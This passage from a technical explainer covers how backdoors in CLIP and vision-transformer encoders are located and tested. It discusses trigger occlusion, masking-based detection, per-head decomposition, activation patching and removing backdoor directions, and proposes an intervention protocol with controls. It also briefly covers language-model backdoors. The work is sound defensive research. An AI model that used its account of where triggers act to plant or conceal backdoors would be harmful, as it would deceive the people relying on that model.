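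The toy encoder shows this same insensitivity even though it keeps all of the content, so the effect does not prove that the encoder has discarded the content. Suppose the accurate text has a similarity of 0.30 with a clean image and the random text 0.15, a difference of 0.15. The trigger and the rescaling shrink the content's contribution by a factor of 5.3, so the difference for the triggered image is less than 0.03, provided that both texts are equally similar to the trigger's direction.

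Huang, Erfani and colleagues also searched the original Conceptual Captions data and found an unintended backdoor associated with pictures of a birthday cake. A popular model released by the OpenCLIP project had learned it. Web data contain many repeated marks, such as watermarks, logos and stock images that differ only in a detail. If a mark keeps appearing with the same words, contrastive training can link the two in the same way that it links an attacker's patch and captions.

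Researchers often train a reference encoder on Conceptual Captions and call it clean because they added no poison. If the suspect encoder learned from the same images, both encoders will respond similarly to the birthday cake, and subtracting one's responses from the other's will remove this backdoor from the results.

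## Experiments that test the mechanism directly

Heatmaps, scatter plots and neighbour counts describe what an encoder does with an image. In an intervention, the experimenter changes one thing, such as a region of the image or the output of one attention head, keeps the rest the same, and measures how the embedding changes. If the embedding of a triggered image moves back towards that of the clean image, what the experimenter changed was part of the cause.

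Interventions can test whether a part of the encoder is necessary for the backdoor or sufficient for it. A part is necessary if the backdoor fails when its contribution is removed on a triggered image. It is sufficient if adding that contribution on a clean image sets off the backdoor. Suppose the banana caption has to gain 0.10 on the church caption for an attack to succeed, and two heads each add 0.15 when the trigger is present. Each head is then sufficient but not necessary, because the attack succeeds with either one alone. A researcher who removed one head at a time would see the attack succeed both times and miss both heads. If the attack needed a gain of 0.20 instead, each head would be necessary but not sufficient.

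### Covering the brightest part of a heatmap

The simplest intervention is to edit the image without changing the network. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, placed a black square where a heatmap was brightest and classified the image again. The square was as large as the trigger, 30 by 30 pixels, so the method assumes that a defender roughly knows the trigger's size.

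Subramanya and colleagues used a hidden-trigger attack, in which no training image visibly contains the trigger. The attacker slightly alters photographs of the target class so that the network's features for them resemble those of triggered images from another class, the source class. They altered 600 photographs, or 0.05% of the ImageNet training set, and averaged the results over ten pairs of source and target classes. Attack success here is the share of triggered source-class images that the network assigned to the target class. The first three networks in the table are convolutional and the others are transformers.

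| Network | Attack success before | Attack success after covering | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

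In ViT-Base, covering one spot highlighted by the map cut attack success by 73%. A randomly placed square of this size in a 224-pixel image would cover at least half of the trigger only about 1.5% of the time, so the map evidently highlighted the trigger in most images. The highlighted region was therefore necessary for the attack. To test whether it is also sufficient, one can cut it out and paste it onto other images, as PatchSearch does.

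The black square barely affected the attack in the convolutional networks. Subramanya and colleagues report that the brightest region missed the trigger in these networks even when the attack succeeded, and they see this as a difference between the two kinds of network. But they used GradRollout, a class-specific form of attention rollout, for the transformers, and Grad-CAM and a related gradient method for the convolutional networks. Some or all of the difference may therefore come from the maps.

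Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer on the poisoned data, leaving the encoder frozen and free of any backdoor. The encoder still passed on enough information about the trigger for the last layer to use, and the attention map highlighted the trigger. The experiment is often relevant to backdoored classifiers, but it is not evidence of a backdoored encoder, because a map can highlight a trigger that is necessary for the prediction even when the encoder is clean.

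### Masking an image step by step

Covering one spot only works for small triggers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, instead cover the image gradually in random order, which requires neither a map nor any knowledge of the trigger. For each test image, their method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a 16×16 grid and mask the 256 squares one after another in random order. Stop after three quarters of them, because heavier masking also changes the embeddings of clean images a lot.
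2. Embed every masked version and compute the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between the embeddings.
3. Average the distances between the first five embeddings and multiply the result by a scaling factor to get a radius. The factor is 5 for small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.
4. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering method that puts points in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them. The radius determines what counts as close.
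5. Flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

Because DBSCAN follows chains, the embeddings of a clean image can drift far and still form one cluster, as long as each step is small. The embeddings of a triggered image should hardly move at first, which makes the radius tiny, and then jump when the masks have covered enough of the trigger. For example, if the first five embeddings of a clean image in CLIP are 0.002 apart on average, the radius is 0.1. If those of a triggered image are 0.0001 apart, the radius is 0.005, and a jump of 0.3 would easily split the sequence.

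Huang and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which 5% of the images had a trigger:

| Attack | Encoder | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision (blended) | CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% |

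Drupe is an attack designed to make the embeddings of triggered images hard to distinguish from those of clean ones. BadVision targets the image encoder inside a vision-language model.

The method finds most triggered images, but it flags too many clean ones for everyday use. In the CLIP ViT-B/32 test, it flagged about 2,400 of 2,500 triggered images and about 12,200 of 47,500 clean ones, so only 16% of the flagged images had a trigger. With a coarser 8×8 grid, it flagged 86.4% of triggered images and 6.67% of clean ones, which raised the share of flagged images with a trigger to about 41%.

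The choice of radius may explain some of the false alarms. If the first masks cover plain sky, the embedding of a clean image barely moves and the radius becomes tiny. An ordinary change later, such as when a mask covers a bird's head, could then split the sequence.

### What a jump in the embedding can prove

Huang and colleagues attribute the jump in the embedding to a shift in attention. In their account, the encoder directs almost no attention to the real content while the trigger works, which they call attention hijacking. Once the masks disable the trigger, attention returns to the content, and this "attention restoration" makes the embedding jump. They support the account with attention maps and t-SNE plots. In the plots, the masked versions of a clean image form a smooth path, while those of a triggered image form two clusters.

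The paper's own results show that a jump can occur without a shift in attention weights. The method flagged 95.78% of triggered images in ResNet-18 and 82.75% in ResNet-34, and neither network has attention layers.

The toy encoder that adds the same vector βt to every triggered image also produces the jump. Suppose masking changes the content from c to c′ while the trigger still works. The cosine distance between the two triggered embeddings is

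$$\frac{1-c\cdot c'}{1+\beta^2}$$

With β = 5.2, this is 1/28 of the distance between the clean embeddings, so the embedding hardly moves. If the trigger suddenly stops working, β drops to zero and the distance jumps to at least 0.8. This encoder has no attention and keeps all of the content. So the observations fit the attention account, but they also fit any encoder that detects the trigger, adds something large to the embedding, and stops doing so below some threshold.

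The jump is still related to the backdoor. In the Drupe experiment, the attack succeeded on 89.51% of the 523 triggered images that the method flagged, but on only 48.98% of the 109 that it missed. This means the method flagged about 90% of the triggered images on which the attack worked and about 50% of those on which it failed, compared with 19% of clean images. The trigger therefore often caused a jump without producing the target class. The trigger was a white square covering almost a tenth of the picture, so it could also affect an encoder without a backdoor. Running the same masks on a reference encoder would show how often this happens.

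A researcher who knows the trigger could also choose the order in which the grid squares are masked. The BadCLIP trigger in these experiments is a 32-pixel square in the middle of the image, and four grid squares contain 77% of it. When the order is random, the second of these four is masked at about step 103 on average. If the trigger causes the jump, masking the four squares first should move the jump to the first few steps, and masking them last should delay it until the end. A large jump while the trigger is still fully visible would need another explanation.

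*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the same group, reports that a patch trigger draws nearly all heads to the same spot, whereas a blended trigger makes some heads spread their attention over most of the image and others concentrate on a few patches. DetectViT measures how similar the heads' attention maps are and how much the maps' entropy varies between heads. It takes the highest value of each score over all layers and flags an image if either is more than three standard deviations above the average for 64 to 128 clean images.

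Against BadCLIP on a ViT-B/32, DetectViT flagged every triggered image and only 0.17% of clean ones, so attention in this encoder does change when the trigger is present. But DetectViT reads the attention weights without altering them, so its success can't show that the change in attention causes the change in the embedding. It also compares images, not encoders, so the optimised patch might have the same effect in a clean CLIP model.

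### Splitting the embedding into contributions

Experiments inside the encoder can separate attention from everything else. The layers of a vision transformer add their results to the class token one after another, so its final state is a sum:

$$z=x_0+\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{j}a_{\ell,h,j}\,W_{\ell,h}\,v_{\ell,h,j}+\sum_{\ell}m_\ell$$

Here x₀ is the class token's initial state. The middle term sums what the token receives from each position j through each head h in each layer ℓ, which is the attention weight times the converted value vector. The last term sums the MLP outputs m. In a ViT-B/32, there are 7,200 contributions from attention (12 layers × 12 heads × 50 positions) and 12 from MLPs.

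CLIP then rescales the sum and maps the result into the embedding space that images share with text. The rescaling factor is fixed for a given image, so each contribution accounts for a separate part of the embedding and of its similarity to any caption. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head, or one patch through one head, adds to the similarity with "a photo of a banana".

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, used such a decomposition to compare attacks. They found that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, concentrated in the last layer. Triggers that alter the whole image mainly affect MLPs, spread over several late layers. Some last-layer heads are unaffected by the trigger, and some keep their specialised roles, such as representing colour or location.

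For patch triggers, these results support looking at the last layer, where most of the affected heads are. They are also another reason to draw a separate map for each head, because an average map can't show that some heads still represent the picture's real content.

For whole-image triggers, the results undermine the last-layer attention map as evidence. Most of the trigger's effect comes from MLPs, which have no attention weights to draw, and much of it comes from earlier layers. A map could look normal while the MLPs move the embedding towards "banana".

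Information about whole-image triggers can still reach the class token only through attention. The decomposition counts only what each component adds directly to the final sum. If a head in layer 8 passes on a weak signal of the trigger and an MLP in layer 10 turns it into a large contribution towards "banana", the decomposition attributes nearly all of the effect to the MLP, even though removing the head might stop the attack just as well as removing the MLP.

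A head that attends to the trigger may still count as unaffected in the decomposition, because the decomposition also includes the value vectors. The unaffected heads therefore don't necessarily contradict DetectViT, which detects patch triggers because nearly all heads attend to the same spot. DetectViT considers only where the heads attend and picks the most extreme layer.

The decomposition becomes an intervention only when someone changes one of its terms. He and colleagues do this in one of their defences, all of which run while the model is in use, by repairing what the affected heads contribute. They also propose detecting those heads, or rejecting images for which too many heads are affected. They report that their experiments confirm that these defences work.

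Of the three experiments, repair reveals the most about the mechanism. If replacing the contributions of a few heads restores the correct classification, those heads were necessary for the attack. If the replacements are averages over many other images, the result also shows that the embedding had kept the image's content, because the averages add no information about this image and the content must have come from the rest of the network. Using the same heads' outputs for the photograph without the trigger wouldn't show this, because those outputs would bring the content back.

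### Concepts in individual heads

Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C^2 ATTACK*, examined what individual heads represent before and after an attack. They fine-tuned two classifiers based on CLIP's ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-10, one with clean data and one with a BadNet patch trigger. They then used TextSpan, a method that describes the output of a CLIP head with words, to find the top five concepts for each of four heads, with and without the trigger in the images. The number of concepts in common shows how much the trigger changed each head:

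| Head | Concepts in common, clean training | Concepts in common, backdoor training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 22, head 8 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The cleanly trained network is a good reference because it hardly changed when given the same trigger. The contrast between the two heads in layer 23, the last layer, also agrees with He and colleagues' finding that only some last-layer heads are affected.

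The concepts are less reliable. The description of the head in layer 20 changed from "basket", "bedclothes", "counter", "cup" and "fence" to "chest of drawers", "faucet", "food", "minibike" and "polka dots", although CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. The words are the closest matches in a fixed list, and a small change in a head's output can reorder matches that are nearly tied. Hu and colleagues conclude that backdoors work by manipulating such concepts, but they observed the heads without altering them, and a head's description could change completely without affecting the classification. The evidence also covers only four of 384 heads, one attack and one dataset, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

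### Copying activations from one image to another

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component matters. The researcher runs the network on two versions of an input, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and runs the remaining layers. (The name does not refer to image patches.) Copying from a clean run into a triggered one tests whether the component is necessary for the backdoor's effect, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient.

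Much of this work on backdoors concerns language models. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, tests whether single attention heads are sufficient to produce the backdoor's effect. The test replaces a head's output on a clean input with that head's average output on triggered inputs, and measures how much more likely the attacker's output becomes. The author then switches off the heads with the largest effect to test whether they are necessary. In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), switching off about 3% of a language model's heads reduced attack success by about 90%.

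*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) intervenes on attention weights, the quantity that a heatmap displays. It replaces one head's weights with equal weights for all positions and leaves the value vectors unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, doing this to individual heads in the critical layers lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger and the head. So at least in this language model, the backdoor depended on how particular heads distributed attention across positions. The same experiment would be straightforward to repeat with the class token of an image encoder.

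Such experiments have worked in CLIP's image encoder, though for a different kind of attack. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues studied typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object misleads the model. They located attention heads in the second half of the network that causally carry information about the writing to the class token. CLIP acquires these heads in ordinary training, so an encoder can have heads that respond to one kind of added pattern even if nobody planted a backdoor.

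The most extensive interventions on backdoored vision transformers come from Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They used ViT-B/16 classifiers that others had trained on poisoned data with wrong labels. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the difference between a triggered image's internal state and that of the same image without the trigger:

$$r^{\ell}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x^{\ell}_{i,\text{triggered}}-x^{\ell}_{i,\text{clean}}\right)$$

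They then added this vector to the states of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images, either at the class token alone or at all positions. In a separate experiment, they edited the weights so that no layer could write anything along the direction of r. With r scaled to length one, each weight matrix W that writes to the positions' states became

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-r\,r^{\top}W$$

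The table shows averages over 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time:

| Condition | Images assigned to the target class | Triggered images assigned to their true class |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images, no intervention | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| r added to clean images, class token only | 67.6% | – |
| r added to clean images, all positions | 93.7% | – |
| r subtracted from triggered images, class token only | – | 21.3% |
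| r subtracted from triggered images, all positions | – | 53.8% |
| Direction removed from the weights, triggered images | 6.7% | 64.7% |

Adding one fixed vector to the class token sent two thirds of clean images to the target class, which is good evidence that changing this token alone is sufficient to produce the backdoor's effect. Adding the average difference at every position redirected more images, but this is less surprising. In an early layer, each position's state still closely reflects its image patch, so the change is much like pasting the trigger onto the picture.

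Removing the direction from the weights tests whether the backdoor depends on it. The removal nearly eliminated the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%, so it did not work by damaging the whole network. The exception was the blended attack on CIFAR-100, where attack success in one model fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, apparently because some of that backdoor works through other directions.

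After this edit, the models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. This doesn't prove that the original final state still held the content, because the edit blocks the trigger's usual effect in every layer, including the early ones. Subtracting r from the class token alone tests more closely what the class token retained, and it raised accuracy from 2.1% to 21.3%. But if r is subtracted before the last layer, later attention can still bring in content from the other positions.

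Karayalçin and colleagues also changed the class token at different layers. With fixed patterns such as BadNet patches and blended images, the change had little effect in early layers and then became effective within two or three layers. With subtler triggers such as WaNet's warping, it became effective earlier. They suggest that every patch of a warped image contains a small sign of the trigger that the network can detect separately, whereas detecting a fixed pattern requires different features at different positions. In DeiT-S, a smaller transformer, changing the class token worked only in the last few layers for a BadNet patch but already worked in the middle layers for WaNet. The BadNet result fits He and colleagues' finding that patch triggers act mainly through last-layer heads.

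These models are classifiers, and the vector r contains the network's normal response to a visible trigger as well as the effect of the backdoor. Repeating these steps on CLIP, with a reference encoder for comparison, would address both limitations.

### A protocol for one suspect encoder

Suppose the suspect encoder is a CLIP ViT-B/32, the trigger is a 16-pixel square of noise, and the target class is "banana". The reference encoder is the same public model after further training on the same data without the poisoned images. The researcher needs 500 labelled photographs of things other than bananas, half for finding components that seem important and half for testing them. The encoder has 144 attention heads, and with 250 photographs the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points, so a few heads will look important by chance in the first half and need to be checked on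 the second.

Attack success is too coarse for measuring the effect of single components. A better measure is the gap g, the image's similarity to the banana caption minus its similarity to the caption for its true class. The share of the trigger's effect that an intervention undoes is then

$$R=\frac{g_{\text{triggered}}-g_{\text{changed}}}{g_{\text{triggered}}-g_{\text{clean}}}$$

If g is −0.05 for the clean image, 0.10 for the triggered one and 0.04 after the intervention, R is 0.4. The intervention has undone 40% of the effect, even though the image is still classified as a banana. The trigger may hardly change g in the reference encoder, which makes R unstable, so it is better to report the change in g for that encoder.

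1. **Measure both encoders before changing anything.** Record attack success, the cosines between triggered images, and their similarity to banana captions and banana photographs. Train a linear probe on triggered images with their true labels, and compute the trigger-attention share for each head. Repeat everything with a harmless square of different noise.
2. **Change the image.** Cover the trigger with a grey square, then cover an equally large area elsewhere. Also paste the trigger onto plain grey images to see whether it works without any content.
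3. **Exchange the outputs of heads.** Copy what each head adds to the class token from the clean photograph into the run with the trigger, and then the other way round. Test the most important heads together as well as separately, because one may compensate for another.
4. **Exchange only the attention weights in the last layer.** Use the clean photograph's weights with the triggered photograph's value vectors, and then the reverse.
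5. **Exchange the outputs of MLPs at the class token**, one layer at a time and then in groups.
6. **Change the finished embedding.** Average the shift caused by the trigger over the first half of the photographs, subtract it from the triggered embeddings of the second half, and classify them again.

The fourth step tests the attention map most directly. Suppose a head gives the trigger's cell a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the same cell in the clean photograph. Each unit of weight moves the class token towards "banana" by 1.0 with the trigger and by 0.1 without it, so the cell contributes 0.30 in the triggered photograph. Replacing the triggered weights with the clean ones reduces this to 0.02, so the shift in attention is necessary for nearly all of the effect. It is not sufficient, because the cell must also contain information about the trigger. Giving the clean photograph the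 triggered weights yields only 0.03.

Each result supports a specific claim only if the control turns out differently:

| Result | Control | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the trigger stops the attack | Covering another area has little effect | The visible trigger is necessary |
| Clean outputs of a few heads give R near 1 | The same number of other heads give R near 0 | Those heads are necessary |
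| Triggered outputs of those heads turn clean photographs into "bananas" | Their outputs for the harmless square do not | Those heads are sufficient |
| Clean last-layer attention weights give R near 1 | The same exchange for the harmless square hardly changes g | The attention shift on the map is necessary |
| Clean MLP outputs give R near 1 | MLPs in other layers give R near 0 | The backdoor's effect passes through those MLPs |
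| Subtracting the average shift restores the true classes | Subtracting a random vector of the same length does not | The embedding kept the content |

A negative result for a single component is weak evidence, since another component may have taken over its role. But if exchanging all last-layer attention outputs at once leaves R near zero, the last layer's attention is not necessary for the attack, no matter how bright the trigger looks on the map.

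A blended trigger requires a different second step, because there is no spot to cover. The researcher can reduce the trigger's strength from 0.2 to zero and record g at each level, using a different noise pattern as the control. The fourth step still works, but it probably matters less, since He and colleagues found that such triggers act mainly through MLPs. The fifth step should then produce the larger values of R, especially when the researcher exchanges several late MLPs together.
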